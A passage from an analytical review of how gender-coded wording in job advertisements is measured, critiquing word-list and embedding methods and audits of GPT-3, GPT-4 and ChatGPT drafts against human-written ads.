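The method picks up similarities that a word list would miss. On a scale with a maximum of 1, a sentence asking for analytical and problem-solving skills had a similarity of 0.72 with one asking for drive and ambition, but only 0.41 with one about willingness to mentor students. The method rated one half-advertisement as communal even though it offered "a competitive salary", because most of it was about mentoring, community and equal opportunities.

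The new assumption is that the three groups reflect gender coding. K-means sorts any text into three groups if the user asks for three. The researchers then named the groups using the same word list they wanted to improve on. They called one group "agentic" because 5.38% of its words were masculine-coded, and another "communal" because 3.81% of its words were feminine-coded. The published examples suggest that the groups are instead roughly personal qualities, subject matter, and statements about diversity and mentoring. These are parts of an academic job advertisement, and they would probably form separate groups even if gender stereotypes didn't exist.

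The two methods also give very different results for whole advertisements:

| Method | Agentic | Balanced | Communal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 59.1% | 16.1% | 24.8% |
| Embeddings | 20.9% | 79.0% | 0.04% |

Two or three of the 6,031 advertisements (0.04%) were labelled communal. Averaging is a likely cause of this low share, since an advertisement with a few pushy sentences, a few warm ones and many technical ones will score near the middle. Dikshit and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can lose context and that the groups overlap. They measured how well the groups separated mathematically but did not ask readers to judge them, so there is no more reason to trust the embedding labels than the word counts.

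### Measuring the distance to "woman" and "man"

*Gender bias in large language models*, a Brazilian article from 2024, scores 34,881 job postings from LinkedIn and the Brazilian site Vagas.com. Despite its title, the study did not have a language model write anything. Instead of a list of stereotyped traits, it uses Word2Vec, an older technique that gives each word one fixed embedding. The embeddings came from a large collection of general Portuguese texts.

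The researchers averaged the embeddings of all the words in a posting. They did the same for a set of feminine words and a set of masculine words, and then measured which set the posting was closer to. Their measure was cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers *x* and *y*:

cosine similarity = (*x* · *y*) ÷ (|*x*| × |*y*|)

Here *x* · *y* is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |*x*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *x*. The result is 1 if the two lists point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The embeddings in this study had 50, 100 or 300 numbers, but this example uses two. If a posting is (2, 1), the feminine set (1, 1) and the masculine set (1, −1), the similarities are 0.95 and 0.32, so the posting counts as closer to the feminine set. In this study, a larger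 difference between the two similarities counts as more bias.

The advantage is that every word contributes, including coded words that nobody thought to put on a list. But Word2Vec gives "competitive" the same numbers whether it describes a person or a salary, so that problem remains. Researchers must also choose gender words instead of coded words, and the results depended heavily on that choice. The researchers ran six tests, each with two versions of Word2Vec that learn from text in slightly different ways. The table gives the share of postings for which both versions pointed to the same gender and, among those, the share closer to the feminine set.

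| Gender words | Pronouns in postings | Versions agreed | Closer to feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sets | Kept | 79% | 68% |
| Original sets | Removed | 80% | 69% |
| Sets with pronouns added | Kept | 64% | 50% |
| Sets with pronouns added | Removed | 64% | 49% |
| Shorter sets | Kept | 64% | 69% |
| Only "woman" and "man" | Kept | 42% | 69% |

The result changed from a clear feminine majority to an even split when the gender sets also included a few demonstrative pronouns (words like "this" and "that", which have masculine and feminine forms in Portuguese). With only "woman" and "man", the two versions disagreed more often than they agreed. Even the similarity between "woman" and "female" fell from 0.77 to 0.43 in one version when the embeddings grew from 50 to 300 numbers. The paper concludes that this kind of analysis needs caution, and its results support that conclusion. The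 study also did not test the method's assumption that a posting close to "woman" in general Portuguese writing will seem feminine to a job seeker.

### Short advertisements

Longer advertisements have higher raw counts, and length also affects how reliable a label is. In the German study, 100W found an average of only 5.3 coded words per advertisement, and FührMINT found about 11. With so few words, chance has a large effect on the label.

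Suppose a writer's style is mildly masculine, so that each coded word has a 60% chance of being masculine and a 40% chance of being feminine. An advertisement with five coded words will have a masculine majority 68% of the time. With 15 coded words the figure is 79%, and with 25 it is 85%. These figures are generous because they assume that the words occur independently, and people and models both repeat themselves. Short drafts will therefore produce more contradictory labels than long ones in the same style, and averages over many drafts are much more reliable.

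The length of each section of the advertisement also affects the score. Dikshit and colleagues found that agentic and communal passages both became more common towards the end, after the introduction to the university and the post. A draft without the employer's introduction will have a higher density of coded words even if it describes the candidate in the same terms. An auditor could avoid this by scoring only the section about the candidate, but Mihaljević and colleagues had to score whole texts because they lacked reliable information on where each section began.

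### Old lists and other languages

Gaucher and colleagues published their North American list in 2011, drawing on even older research on stereotypes. Stereotypes change, and Mihaljević and colleagues cite evidence that the way people see themselves in agentic and communal terms has partly shifted. They also note that most of the underlying theory comes from studies of white college students, so nobody knows how well it describes other job seekers. The list also misses newer vocabulary such as "ninja", so an advertisement for a "coding ninja" gets no masculine points for that word.

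Some researchers have begun to build replacements. *Language in job advertisements and the reproduction of labor force gender and racial segregation*, published in *PNAS Nexus*, develops an inventory that covers both gendered language and the language of equality, diversity and inclusion. Auditors who count the two separately don't have to treat "an inclusive workplace" as a feminine trait. Researchers still need to test a new inventory in experiments with readers before its scores can be trusted more than the old ones.

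Translation adds further problems. Chernykh reports that Matfield has declined to offer Gender Decoder in other languages because she has no data showing that the effect exists in them. Developers of German tools have mostly translated the English words and adapted the stems. Even careful translation can change the results. Researchers who tested a German version of LIWC, the word-counting program behind the 2011 percentages, found a good match with English for most categories but substantial differences for some.

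A bigger gap is that the scores don't measure grammatical gender. A German advertisement with a masculine job title, such as *Elektroniker* ("electronics technician"), can still score as perfectly balanced. Of the four German tools, BetterAds checks for this and suggests alternatives. The comparison of the tools left out job titles, although Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle found that the title is the part that affects women's applications. An audit of a model's German or Portuguese advertisements would need a separate score for the forms of titles and pronouns, because a list of trait words will miss them.

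### The case for word lists

Despite these faults, the great advantage of a word list is that anyone can see how it scored a text, provided the list is published. FührMINT publishes its word stems, so outsiders can see that it counts "flextime" as masculine. BetterAds and 100W keep their dictionaries private, and the researchers had to read Stafff's web code to learn how it calculated scores. Anyone who applies a published list to the same text with the same counting rule will also get the same result. With embeddings, an auditor has to fix the model, the number of dimensions and often a random starting point before anyone else can reproduce the score.

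Unlike the embedding scores, word lists also have a link to the 2011 experiments, but the link is weaker than the tools make it appear. The experiments tested whole advertisements containing many coded words, not each word separately. Chernykh also identifies 13 stems that Matfield added later, including "driven", "collab" and "inclusive". "Driven" helped to make DataIQ's data scientist advertisement "masculine-coded", and the other two masculine matches described a data scientist's routine work.

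The experiments give even less support to subtracting one count from the other. A difference score treats an advertisement with six masculine-coded and six feminine-coded words the same as one with none, which assumes that "supportive" can cancel out "competitive". Mihaljević and colleagues know of no research showing that it can. Auditors should therefore report the masculine and feminine densities separately. They should also publish the matched words with their counts, so that readers can exclude "Responsibilities" and "competitive salary" and check whether the result still holds.

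## What did the first audit, of GPT-3, find?

The first audit of AI-written job advertisements tested GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI offered before ChatGPT. *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements* (Borchers, Gala and colleagues, 2022) reported that GPT-3's advertisements scored as more biased than human ones and that asking for unbiased wording barely changed the score. Extra training on well-chosen human advertisements lowered the score considerably. All these results depend on an unusual measure of bias, which counts many words that have little to do with gender and leaves out feminine-coded words.

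The seven researchers belonged to the Oxford Artificial Intelligence Society. They presented the work at a workshop that accepted 28 of 33 submissions, according to the preface of *The 4th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2022). Their paper's title comes from a GPT-3 draft that began "Handsome carpenter with an eye for detail needed". English speakers mostly call men handsome, but the word isn't on the 2011 list. *Probing social bias in labor market text generation by ChatGPT* (2024) notes more generally that counts from fixed lists may miss unlisted cues.

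### Fifteen jobs, chosen by GPT-3's guesses

The researchers started from British employment statistics and kept occupations with at least 40,000 workers and at least 1,000 advertisements on a popular job site. To choose among these, they had GPT-3 complete the text "What gender is the plumber? The plumber is a" 1,000 times, one token at a time, and did the same for every other occupation. They had tried five versions of this prompt and picked the one that most often produced a gendered word.

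From the answers they calculated a margin for each job, which amounts to:

margin = (male answers − female answers) / (male answers + female answers)

A margin of 1 means that every gendered answer was male, −1 means that every one was female, and 0 means an even split. The engineer's margin of 0.92 corresponds to 96% male answers. The audit used the five most male, the five most female and five nearly neutral jobs:

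| Group | Jobs and margins |
|---|---|
| Female | nurse (−1.00), housekeeper (−1.00), occupational therapist (−1.00), secretary (−0.99), social worker (−0.99) |
| Neutral | tester (−0.03), artist (0.02), administrator (0.07), project manager (0.08), writer (0.13) |
| Male | plumber (1.00), carpenter (1.00), electrician (1.00), software developer (0.98), engineer (0.92) |

These groups reflect GPT-3's predictions, not the actual share of men and women in each job. The "neutral" administrator, for example, sounds much like the administrative assistant in the 2011 studies, a job in which 97% of workers were women. Choosing the extremes still makes sense for a first test, because any effect of GPT-3's gender associations on its wording should be easiest to see in these jobs.

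### The advertisements

For the human baseline, Borchers and colleagues collected 85 live advertisements for each job in January 2022, or 1,275 in total. They assumed people had written all of them, which was a much safer assumption ten months before ChatGPT's release than it is now.

GPT-3 then wrote 5,400 advertisements from nine neutral prompts, all variations on "Write a job ad for a carpenter" (9 prompts × 15 jobs × 40 drafts). These are the baseline for every percentage below. It wrote another 5,400 from nine diversity prompts, and 5,397 of these remained after the researchers removed duplicates. They kept the default settings, including a temperature of 1, because a recruiter without technical training would probably do the same. They set a limit of 500 tokens because drafts in a trial stopped getting longer beyond that point.

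The remaining drafts came from fine-tuned versions of GPT-3. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on a small set of examples, so that its output becomes more like them. It takes some basic programming but no access to the model's original training data. The researchers made three fine-tuned models:

- one trained on 1,163 of the real advertisements, covering all 15 jobs
- one trained on the 127 real advertisements with the lowest bias scores, about 10% of those for each job
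- one trained on the 125 with the highest bias scores, chosen in the same way.

Each model wrote 600 advertisements, 40 per job. Removing duplicates left 596 from the high-bias model. The computing for the whole project cost $362.84.

### The composite score

Borchers and colleagues worried that any single word list would miss some gender-coded language, so they started with six measures. Each is the share of an advertisement's words that appear on a particular list.

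| Measure | Words it counts | In the final score? |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine words | The masculine half of the 2011 list | Yes |
| Feminine words | The feminine half of the 2011 list | No |
| Superlatives | Words of extreme praise or criticism, following research on recommendation letters for men and women | Yes |
| Gender-ladenness | A set of 2,311 words that people had rated for gender associations | Yes |
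| Power and agency | Verbs such as "dominates", which give their subject power or initiative | No |
| Emotional ratings | Words rated above 0.75 out of 1 for pleasantness, intensity or dominance | Yes |

The audit used principal component analysis, which summarizes measurements that partly overlap, to decide which measures belonged together. Tall people tend to be heavier and have bigger feet, so a single number for "size" can capture much of the information in height, weight and shoe size. The method finds the weighted sum of the measurements that varies most from one advertisement to the next. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

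In the real advertisements, these two components accounted for 28% and 18% of the variation. Six completely unrelated measures on a common scale would give about 17% per component, so the six had something in common, but not a great deal. Four of them pointed in similar directions: masculine words, superlatives, gender-ladenness and emotional ratings. The researchers took this as the masculine side of the data and used a plain average of the four as their bias score:

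score = (masculine words + superlatives + gender-laden words + emotional words) / (4 × all words)

Suppose an 80-word draft contains two masculine-coded words, one superlative, four gender-laden words and twelve emotional words, with no word on more than one list. Its score is 19 / 320 = 0.059, the same as GPT-3's average for neutral prompts. If an editor replaces both masculine-coded words with neutral ones, the score falls to 0.053, a drop of about 10%. If the editor instead replaces four cheerful words with unemotional ones, it falls to 0.047, a drop of about 21%. In practice the lists overlap, so a single word can count several times.

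### The results

| Advertisements | Bias score relative to neutral prompts | Realism (classifier) | Realism (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, neutral prompts | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Real advertisements | −15.4% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3, diversity prompts | −1.3% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuned on all | −17.1% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuned on low-bias | −41.8% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned on high-bias | +9.0% | 0.96 | 0.90 |

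Real advertisements scored 15.4% lower than GPT-3's, so GPT-3's scored about 18% higher than real ones. Fine-tuning on all the real advertisements removed this gap, as expected if the model had learned to imitate them. Fine-tuning on the low-bias set produced advertisements that scored about 31% lower than real ones.

The high-bias model is a useful control because it was fine-tuned on almost the same number of examples from real advertisements as the low-bias model, yet its score rose. The researchers conclude that careful selection of the examples matters more than their number, and for this score the contrast supports that conclusion. They also combined diversity prompts with fine-tuning, which made both bias and realism worse.

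For the realism columns, a simple classifier estimated the probability that a text was real, based on which words were common in real advertisements and which in generated ones. Real advertisements averaged 2,846 characters and GPT-3 drafts only 514, so the researchers cut the texts to 500 characters. Three people also judged a sample of about 30 advertisements from each set, and the majority judgment counted. All three agreed in 86% of cases. They recognized nearly every draft from a diversity prompt as machine-written but took all the sampled low-bias drafts for real.

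Advertisements from the fine-tuned models averaged 260 words, compared with 82 for those from the neutral prompts, and included details such as salaries, duties and required experience. They looked more realistic, but some were unusable. One model, asked for a plumber advertisement, wrote one for a temporary hospital nurse. Another draft asked for an engineer who was "Willing to work as a Christian without compromising your values", and one for a writer ended by repeating the word "bonus" dozens of times. Borchers and colleagues don't report how common such failures were. The nurse advertisement could also affect the bias results, because an audit that sorts drafts by the job requested would count its wording as GPT-3's wording for plumbers.

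The paper plots the bias scores for male, female and neutral jobs but doesn't give their values. It reports that fine-tuning on the low-bias set significantly reduced the score in all three groups. The diversity prompts produced a small but significant reduction only for male jobs. Because these results cover changes within each group and the paper gives no scores for individual jobs, readers can't work out a slope across occupations or tell whether GPT-3 amplified, mirrored or softened the differences in human advertisements. The 18% gap is only an overall tilt on this particular score.

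### Asking for an unbiased advertisement

The scores for the individual diversity prompts vary widely around their average. Each score below is an average over roughly 600 advertisements, and a lower score means less measured bias.

| Wording added to the request | Bias score |
|---|---|
| "without any gender bias" | 0.063 |
| "gender neutral" | 0.062 |
| "fair and equal opportunities employer" | 0.062 |
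| "unbiased" (with "compose") | 0.062 |
| "unbiased" (with "write") | 0.060 |
| "appeals equally to men and women" | 0.059 |
| "committed to diversity in our firm" | 0.057 |
| "a firm focused on diversity in hiring" | 0.054 |
| "focused on hiring minority groups" | 0.046 |
| *Average of the nine diversity prompts* | *0.058* |
| *Average of the nine neutral prompts* | *0.059* |

The neutral prompts differed only in details such as "write" or "compose" and "ad" or "advertisement", and they scored between 0.057 and 0.061. Most of the diversity prompts scored within or very close to that range. The most direct requests, for an advertisement "without any gender bias" or a "gender neutral" one, scored slightly worse than any neutral prompt. The difference between the diversity average and the baseline is negligible. Borchers and colleagues describe the diversity average as marginally worse, but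 their tables show it as marginally better.

Only the prompt about minority groups, which doesn't mention gender, made a clear difference, with a score 22% below the neutral average. The published example of its output, an ad for an artist, states that the employer is looking for minorities and ends "If you are an artist of color, please apply!" The ad has 20 words, none of them on the 2011 masculine list. Its score is low because it only states who should apply and describes no personal qualities. An employer who wanted to avoid putting people off might not consider this an improvement, since it replaces coded wording with an explicit preference for one group.

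Other drafts echoed the prompt. A request for a gender-neutral engineering advertisement produced one sentence about needing an engineer, followed by "This is a gender neutral job ad." Another draft included "The job ad should not have any biases in it." GPT-3 apparently treated the instruction as text to include rather than as a rule for choosing words. The neutral prompts led to similar problems. One draft explained that an advertisement for a social worker should list the responsibilities and qualifications, and another defined what an artist is. All of these drafts count towards the averages, although no recruiter would post them.

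The diversity prompts therefore failed partly because GPT-3 did not follow instructions well. Later models follow them much better, so this result isn't evidence of how those models respond to the same request.

### Problems with the bias score

Borchers and colleagues set out to produce advertisements that neither encourage nor discourage applicants of one gender. Their score can't identify such advertisements because it omits feminine-coded words. If GPT-3 had described every nurse as gentle, supportive and understanding, and every secretary as loyal and polite, the score would not have counted this as stereotyping. Adding feminine-coded words can lower the score by making the text longer. But some of those words are pleasant and so probably count as emotional words, which would push the score towards "masculine".

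Leaving out the feminine words has some justification, because in the 2011 studies only the masculine words differed reliably between male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. But those ads were written by people, and an audit has to check whether the finding also holds for a model. The researchers say they dropped the feminine count because its place in the component analysis was "difficult to interpret". They don't discuss what this means for the five female jobs, which made up a third of their sample.

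The score also treats upbeat language as masculine. The researchers use emotional ratings because stereotypes associate women with weakness, passivity and badness, so words with the opposite ratings may lean masculine. This reasoning is plausible for descriptions of men and women in general, but less so for job advertisements, where nearly every employer promises a great team and an exciting opportunity, whatever the job. Superlatives have the same problem. The gender-ladenness measure may be even less informative, because the researchers count the words on that list without using their ratings. As described, a word with feminine associations has the same effect as one with masculine associations.

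These broader lists, rather than the 2011 list, probably account for most of the score. A score of 0.059 means that the four shares average 5.9%. If masculine-coded words made up 1% of GPT-3's text, as they roughly do in human advertisements, the other three shares would have to average about 7.5%. Even at 3%, the others would average nearly 7%. GPT-3's higher score could therefore simply mean that it wrote more enthusiastically than British employers did. The researchers call word lists a "blunt tool" and warn that the lists may carry cultural biases of their own, but they don't raise the possibility that their score measures enthusiasm.

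Length could also explain the gap between GPT-3 and the human writers. Because the score is a density, adding 15 words that are on none of the lists to an 82-word draft would lower it by 15.5%, which is the entire difference between GPT-3 and the real advertisements. A salary, an address and a closing date could easily take up 15 words, and the real advertisements, which were more than five times as long as GPT-3's drafts, would have had many such details. Length can't explain everything, since the high-bias model's score rose even though fine-tuning generally made the drafts longer. But the difference in length makes the 15.4% gap very weak evidence that GPT-3 used more masculine wording than people did.

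### Picking and judging with the same measure

The most impressive result, the 41.8% reduction, has a different weakness. The researchers used their score both to select the 127 low-bias advertisements on which they trained GPT-3 and to judge what it then wrote. A model trained on texts with few superlatives and emotional words will write similar texts, so the lower score shows that the model learned from its examples. Finding out whether the advertisements had become less gendered would require a separate measure, such as ratings from job seekers or a word list that played no part in the selection.

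Borchers and colleagues list the double use of the score as a limitation and call for checks against independent measures of bias. They still recommend fine-tuning in their conclusion as a way to reduce gender bias. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that around 125 examples were enough to change how often GPT-3 used the words on these lists.

It is unclear whether the score measures just one thing in GPT-3's writing. The case for averaging the four measures was that they varied together in real advertisements, but this pattern did not reappear when the researchers repeated the component analysis on GPT-3's drafts from neutral prompts. The drafts may have been too short to show it. In an 82-word text, one word changes a measure by 1.2 percentage points, more than the usual density of masculine-coded words in human advertisements, so chance could easily hide any pattern.

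The researchers report this mismatch but interpret it differently. They suggest that bias may take recognizably different forms in real and generated advertisements, which would fit how easily people and the classifier told the two apart. If so, that would be a reason not to measure both with a score built from the real ones. They don't list this problem among their limitations.

The researchers acknowledge that they have no evidence that advertisements with lower bias scores would attract a more diverse set of applicants, and that even neutral wording might put off some groups. Their measures also cover only men and women. GPT-3 never gave a non-binary answer when they asked about the gender of a job, which they regard as a bias in itself.

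Their prediction about how employers would use GPT-3 soon became outdated. They thought few would use it to write advertisements in the near future, because the cost of checking and adapting the drafts would probably reduce the savings. They thought recruiters were more likely to use it to rewrite existing advertisements, a service one company already offered. Less than five months after the workshop, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let people request a first draft through a web browser.

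## Do ChatGPT and GPT-4 write more masculine ads than people do?

ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably write more masculine advertisements than people do, but the published comparisons are too weak to show by how much. The most detailed figures come from a student poster and from a company that sells software for checking job advertisements, and neither set was peer-reviewed. The GPT-3 audit appeared at a reviewed workshop. GPT-3's advertisements scored about 18% higher than human ones, but the score counted upbeat language as well as masculine-coded words. A conference study from Poland, *A Corpus-Based Study of Gendered Patterns in English Job-Related Texts* (2025), compared about 300 model-written job descriptions with a similar number of real ones, but its main finding concerns differences between occupations.

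### GPT-4 and 839 human advertisements

The most lopsided result is the one on Yanni's student poster from 2025. Yanni used the 2011 word list to label two sets of advertisements of nearly equal size:

| Label | Human ads (839) | GPT-4 ads (836) |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine-coded | 15.1% | 78.5% |
| Feminine-coded | 15.5% | 7.9% |
| Neutral | 69.4% | 13.6% |

GPT-4's masculine-coded advertisements outnumber its feminine-coded ones by almost ten to one, while the human ones are evenly split. Yanni concludes that GPT-4 has a significant male bias. The gap of 63 percentage points in the masculine share can't be due to chance, with more than 800 advertisements in each set, but the study's design might explain some of it.

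Yanni had GPT-4 write as a recruiter, at a temperature of 0.7. The prompts were "dynamic", which presumably means they were templates whose details changed from one advertisement to the next. Yanni reports no drafts written without the recruiter role, so we can't tell whether the role pushed GPT-4 towards corporate language. The temperature may also have exaggerated a mild preference for masculine-coded words.

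A bigger problem is that Yanni doesn't state the labelling rule. If only ties count as neutral, as in the study by Dikshit and colleagues, Yanni's 69.4% is far above their 16.1%. Assuming that masculine and feminine words are equally common and occur independently, human advertisements would have to average only around 0.4 coded words each for about 70% to be ties. At the rates from 2011, an advertisement with so few coded words would be under 30 words long. So either Yanni's human texts were fragments, or the software missed most of their coded words, or the neutral category also included advertisements with slightly more words of one kind.

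A difference in length could account for much of the fall in the neutral share, because longer texts contain more coded words and are less likely to end in a tie or near-tie between masculine and feminine words. But length can't explain why 656 of GPT-4's drafts were masculine-coded and only 66 were feminine-coded. The human advertisements were as likely to be feminine-coded as masculine-coded, so longer texts in the same style should have produced more of both, in roughly equal numbers.

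If GPT-4 and the human writers advertised different jobs, that could bias the comparison. The nearly equal totals would fit a design in which GPT-4 wrote one advertisement for each human one and three drafts failed, but Yanni doesn't say whether the jobs matched. If they didn't, GPT-4 may have had more requests for male-dominated jobs. In the first of the 2011 studies, human advertisements for male-dominated occupations had about one more masculine-coded word per 370 words than those for female-dominated ones. Yanni's token limit capped drafts at roughly that length, so this mismatch would probably add at most one masculine-coded word per draft. A mismatch in the type of work could add more. GPT-4's frequent masculine-coded words included "analytical", "decisions" and "competitor", which sound like office jobs, whereas the human writers' included "active", "superior" and "confident".

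### One deleted heading

Yanni also deleted the heading "Responsibilities:" from GPT-4's drafts, but apparently not from the human advertisements. How much this matters depends on the missing labelling rule. Suppose that every draft originally had the heading once, and that the masculine lead (masculine-coded words minus feminine-coded words) follows a bell curve across drafts. Yanni's percentages then give a rough estimate of what would happen if the heading went back in:

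| Rule for "neutral" | Average masculine lead in GPT-4's ads | Masculine share with heading | Feminine share with heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counts | 1.8 words | 57% | 22% |
| Gap of no more than one word | 5.3 words | 72% | 11% |

Under either rule, most of GPT-4's advertisements would still be masculine-coded. But if only equal counts are neutral, one heading accounts for more than 20 points of the masculine share, and the ratio of masculine-coded to feminine-coded advertisements drops from ten to one to less than three to one. The percentages in the same table give little information about the wording itself, because a masculine share of 78.5% could come from an average surplus of two masculine-coded words per advertisement or of five.

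Some false matches remain in GPT-4's drafts and make them look more feminine than they are. One of their frequent feminine-coded words is "responsible", which matches the same stem as the deleted heading but usually introduces a duty, as in "you will be responsible for the budget". Removing it too would make GPT-4's advertisements score as even more masculine.

The human baseline is also unusually balanced. Dikshit et al. and Dutta found masculine shares between 46% and 59% in their human baselines. GPT-4's 78.5% is well above that range, which makes a masculine tilt easier to believe, but the gap would be roughly 20 to 30 points instead of 63. Even this comparison is loose, because the studies used different rules and covered different fields, and Dutta used a different word list.

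### Develop Diverse's inclusivity scores

Develop Diverse, a company in Copenhagen, sells a platform that checks text for biased language. Its 2023 study was better designed than Yanni's in one respect, because it matched the jobs one to one. The company randomly selected more than 7,000 public job ads from 15 industries, had ChatGPT write an ad for each position, and ran both versions through its platform. The prompts used the job titles, according to *Job Ads Written by ChatGPT are 40% More Biased Than Those Written* (2023), an article on myGwork, a networking site for LGBTQ+ professionals.

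The platform gives a text an inclusivity score from 1 to 100, overall and for particular groups, such as women, older people and people with disabilities. The company calls a score of 90 or more inclusive, 70 to 89 non-inclusive and anything lower strongly non-inclusive. The platform scores gender by detecting agentic and communal language.

Develop Diverse announced that ChatGPT was 41% more likely than a human to write an advertisement biased against women, and 9% more likely to write one biased against men. These sound like probabilities, but the average scores that myGwork published show that they aren't. Human advertisements averaged 66 for women and ChatGPT's averaged 39. The company's percentage is the relative fall in the score:

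"increase in bias" = (human score − model score) / human score = (66 − 39) / 66 = 41%

In 2024 Develop Diverse repeated the exercise with GPT-4 and 1,439 advertisements. It reported that GPT-4's advertisements were "29.3% more biased", with an average overall score of 40.9 against 57.8 for the human ones (57.9 in the company's own rounding). The 29.3% is again a relative fall in the score, which covers disability, age, ethnicity and neurodiversity as well as gender. For women alone, the fall was 21.5%.

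The last column of this table measures bias differently, as the distance from a perfect score of 100, and gives the percentage by which that distance grew:

| Study and group | Human score | Model score | Relative fall in score | Rise in distance from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, overall | 65 | 39 | 40% | 74% |
| 2023, women | 66 | 39 | 41% | 79% |
| 2023, men | 92 | 84 | 9% | 100% |
| 2024, overall | 57.8 | 40.9 | 29.3% | 40% |
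| 2024, women | 61.3 | 48.1 | 21.5% | 34% |
| 2024, men | 93.7 | 88.4 | 5.7% | 86% |

If 100 means no bias, distance from 100 is at least as natural a measure as the one the company chose. Using it reverses the headline finding, because bias against men doubles in 2023 while bias against women rises by 79%. Both calculations are correct, but a percentage change on this scale depends on which end the analyst treats as zero, so the differences in points are safer to compare. In 2023 ChatGPT's score was 27 points below the human score for women and 8 below it for men. In 2024 GPT-4's score was about 13 points below the human score for women and 5 below it for men.

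The company's own categories don't support the claim about likelihood either. In both years, human and model advertisements were, on average, "strongly non-inclusive" towards women. Towards men, human advertisements were on average "inclusive" and the model's were "non-inclusive". To show how much more likely a model is to write a biased advertisement, the company would have to report how many advertisements fell into each category, but it reported only averages.

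### Is a lower score a more masculine advertisement?

The best evidence of a masculine tilt in these studies is the gap between the scores for men and for women. In 2023 the gap was 26 points for human-written advertisements and 45 for ChatGPT's. In 2024 it was 32 points for human-written ones and 40 for GPT-4's, and the company cites this wider gap as a sign of greater gender bias. If masculine-coded words lower the score for women and feminine-coded words lower the score for men, the models used more of both than people did, and the increase was larger for masculine-coded words.

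That interpretation isn't certain, because Develop Diverse also says that agentic language negatively affects everyone, including men. The score for men may therefore fall when an advertisement becomes more masculine. The company has interpreted this score inconsistently. In 2023 it presented ChatGPT's lower score for men as bias against them, but in 2024 it wrote that a very high score for men means a preference for them, so GPT-4's lower score was "actually a good thing".

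The models' scores were also lower for every other group in both studies, including young people and people without disabilities. The models may have written worse advertisements for everyone. They may also have written more text, or more descriptions of the ideal candidate, which would give the platform more words to flag. The company doesn't report how long the advertisements were or whether the score adjusts for length.

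The group scores are not separate pieces of evidence. In 2024 the scores for younger, non-disabled and neurotypical people were identical, at 68.11 for GPT-4 and 76.38 for human writers, so they almost certainly come from one set of words. The overall score isn't a simple average of the group scores, since GPT-4's eleven group scores average about 58 and its overall score was 40.9. Develop Diverse's *AI Bias in Hiring* (2024), an e-book about the same study, describes software that detects which words and phrases affect specific groups, but doesn't give the words or the formula that combines them.

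### GPT-4 had instructions to be inclusive

In the 2024 comparison, the company's linguist, Linea Almgren, explained diversity, equity and inclusion to GPT-4 and then asked it for inclusive advertisements. As far as we know, the human writers had no such instructions. The study therefore compares GPT-4's attempt at inclusive writing with ordinary human advertisements, and provides little evidence of what a recruiter would get from a neutral prompt.

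If the score is valid, GPT-4's failure to beat ordinary employers despite this help reflects worse on it than the headline suggests. But the result could also be a reason to doubt the score. In another study, which Cultural Infusion (2024) summarizes, researchers used ChatGPT to produce one version of job advertisements in neutral language and another that leaned feminine. The neutral version reduced gender bias more, as measured by a detector the researchers had built. The two studies used different measures and instructions, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they give opposite impressions of whether asking for better wording works.

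The change in instructions also makes it hard to compare the company's two studies. The overall "increase in bias" fell from 40% to 29.3%, but Develop Diverse warns readers not to credit GPT-4 with the improvement. The model's overall score rose only from 39 to 40.9, while the human score fell from 65 to about 58. If the human score had stayed at 65, the 2024 figure would have been 37%.

That warning is fair for the overall score but not for the women's score. The gap between the human and model scores for women narrowed by about 14 points, and 9 of those came from the model's score rising from 39 to 48. The newer model, the request for inclusive wording or a different mix of jobs could each have caused that rise.

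Employers are unlikely to have become so much less inclusive in little more than a year, so the fall in the human scores probably has another cause. The second sample may have contained different jobs, or the company may have updated its platform between the studies. Some of the "human" advertisements from 2024 may also have started as ChatGPT drafts, which would lower the human average and shrink the measured gap.

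### The company's interest in the result

Develop Diverse has a commercial interest in finding that ChatGPT writes biased advertisements. The article about the 2023 study ends by naming customers and inviting readers to book a demonstration, and the one about 2024 recommends the company's platform as a remedy. In *Inclusive job ads*, the company goes further and argues that language models "structurally can't solve this" because they produce the most probable wording, which is often biased. The company overlooks the later training that developers use to change what a model writes.

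Develop Diverse's commercial interest doesn't make its numbers false, and the company did publish the declining human scores, which weakened its own account of a changing model. The more serious problem is that it scored the advertisements with the product it sells, and nobody outside the company can reproduce those scores unless it releases the word list and the formula. Yanni's word list is public, so anyone with the two sets of advertisements could recount them under a stated rule.

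Textio, a competitor that also sells software for spotting bias in recruitment, reported a milder result. Its article *ChatGPT writes job posts* found that the advertisements ChatGPT wrote from generic prompts were "predominantly gender-neutral, or close". The article gives no scores for human advertisements, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT's are more or less masculine than the average recruiter's.

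## Do the models amplify, mirror or soften occupational stereotypes?

No published audit establishes whether language models amplify, mirror or soften the gender-coded differences between occupations in human advertisements. Models seem to describe male-typed jobs in more masculine terms than female-typed ones, but human writers do too, so this pattern is consistent with all three possibilities. Distinguishing between them requires gender-coding scores by occupation for both the model and the human writers, which neither the GPT-3 audit nor the poster on GPT-4 gave. The closest formal test covers job applications that ChatGPT wrote in reply to real advertisements. That study reports amplification, although most of its figures look more like softening.

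### How much human advertisements differ

A model can only amplify or soften a difference that already exists, so the size of the difference in human-written advertisements matters. Damelang, Rückel and Stops (2024) measured it in *Gender Stereotyping in the Labor Market*, using 952,151 advertisements in 710 occupations from the German federal employment agency's job site. The advertisements date from October and November 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so people almost certainly wrote them.

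The researchers divided 1,182 advertisements by hand into job descriptions and everything else, and used them to train a program to extract the job descriptions from the full set. This removed company introductions, legal notices and instructions for applicants. In the remaining text, they counted occurrences of 88 agentic and 73 communal words, taken partly from the 2011 list and partly from German research on stereotypes. They pooled the counts for each occupation and labelled the occupation agentic or communal, depending on which kind of word was more common.

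| Occupations | Number | Mostly feminine-coded | Equal | Mostly masculine-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 66% women | 143 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Mixed | 203 | 71% | 2% | 27% |
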